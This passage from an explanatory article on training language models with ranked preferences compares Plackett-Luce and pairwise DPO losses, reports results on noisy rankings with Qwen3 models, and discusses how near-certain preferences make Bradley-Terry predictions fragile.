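The safeguard made results slightly worse with clean data and helped clearly only when every ranking had the wrong winner. Even then, a tau of 0.146 means the model put just 57% of pairs in the right order, against 55% without the safeguard. The larger value of ρ gave worse results than no safeguard. Comparing the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood, because DPO learned from only one chosen and one rejected response, while Plackett-Luce used all four. On clean data with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO scored slightly higher, at 0.298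 against 0.288.

In a second experiment, the model being trained wrote the responses itself and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. These are the shares that the trained model won, with the ρ that worked best for four responses:

| Model | Two responses | Two, robust | Four responses | Four, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
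| Qwen3-0.6B (ρ = 0.02) | 7.8% | 10.2% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (ρ = 0.05) | 25.0% | 27.7% | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Without the safeguard, four responses gave worse results than two. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists force the reward model to make finer distinctions, which adds noise. With the safeguard, four responses did better than two, but only by about a point at most, and two already gave most of the gain.

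### Near-certain preferences

Preferences close to 100% cause a different problem, even when every label is correct, because small changes in them can greatly change the model's predictions for other pairs. Suppose response X beats Z 99% of the time and Y beats Z 98% of the time, but nobody has compared X with Y. The Bradley-Terry model divides the odds that X beats Z by the odds that Y beats Z, and predicts that X beats Y 67% of the time. If X beat Z 98.01% of the time instead, the prediction would be 50%, and at 99.99% it would be 99.5%.

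*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives this example, but reports the last figure as 0.96, which doesn't match its formula. The prediction changes so much because a probability near one barely moves even when the difference in scores changes a lot. Going from 98.01% to 99.99% adds about two percentage points but multiplies the odds by about 200. When the first probability is around 99%, a small change in it changes the prediction by about 22 times as much.

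Xu and Kankanhalli also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. They varied how often the second beat the third, and included no examples comparing the first with the third. Small changes in the data could take the model from almost never preferring one animal over another to almost always preferring it. Some of these jumps happened where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training were the cause.

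Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the fragile region is always smaller for rankings of more than two options than for pairs. For pairs, the region contains every combination of two known pairwise probabilities at which a small change in one of them changes the predicted third probability more than M times as much, where M is any chosen number above 1. For longer rankings, the known quantities are the probabilities of two full rankings that differ only in the order of their last two options, and the prediction is the probability of another full ranking. With M = 2, the region has an area of 0.074 for pairs and less than 0.042 for longer rankings.

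The theorem is narrower than the claim that rankings are more robust than pairs, because it compares the probability of a pairwise result with the probability of a full ranking, which is usually much smaller and so has less room to change. A fitted Plackett-Luce model still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict whether X beats Y, so the prediction depends on the other pairwise probabilities exactly as it does in a Bradley-Terry model. Longer rankings can help because someone who ranks X, Y and Z compares X with Y directly, so there is less need to infer that preference from two lopsided comparisons with Z.

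### Where do the gains come from?

A method that trains on longer rankings usually changes the data as well as the loss. It uses more responses, often from stronger models, and ranks them with a reward model.

The results from Song and colleagues let us separate the effect of the first of these from that of the loss. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised the result of DPO, a pairwise method, by 11.4 points and that of PRO by 12.6. Switching from DPO to PRO on the same data changed the result by between −0.6 and +3.9 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the new responses and their rankings.

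When researchers held the feedback fixed and changed only the loss, the largest gains came from losses that do not use Plackett-Luce. The Mallows loss beat Plackett-Luce on AlpacaEval before the length adjustment, and the f-divergence losses beat it on all four models that Haldar and colleagues tested. The evidence that the Plackett-Luce likelihood improves on training with pairs is weaker, because it consists mainly of small differences in experiments where the two methods may have used different amounts of data.

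The scoring model's effect is harder to isolate because that model supplied the rankings in most of these experiments. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) trained on a measure of ranking quality from search engines and reported better results than earlier pairwise and listwise methods. Despite the title, a reward model judged the responses, and the paper acknowledges that the model's preferences may differ from people's.

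When the rankings come from a reward model that gives each response a fixed score, the likelihood is better understood as a convenient training loss than as a description of how anyone chose. The Plackett-Luce model estimates the gaps between options from how often judges change their answers, but such a reward model sorts the same list the same way every time, so its rankings discard the gaps between its scores. A developer who has the scores could train on them directly, or at least use the gaps, as PRO's optional refinement does.

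A cleaner test would have people and a reward model rank the same responses. For each set of rankings, researchers could then train one model on the whole rankings and another on all the pairs from them, with the same number of passes through the responses. That would show how much the likelihood contributes and whether its contribution differs between human and reward-model rankings.
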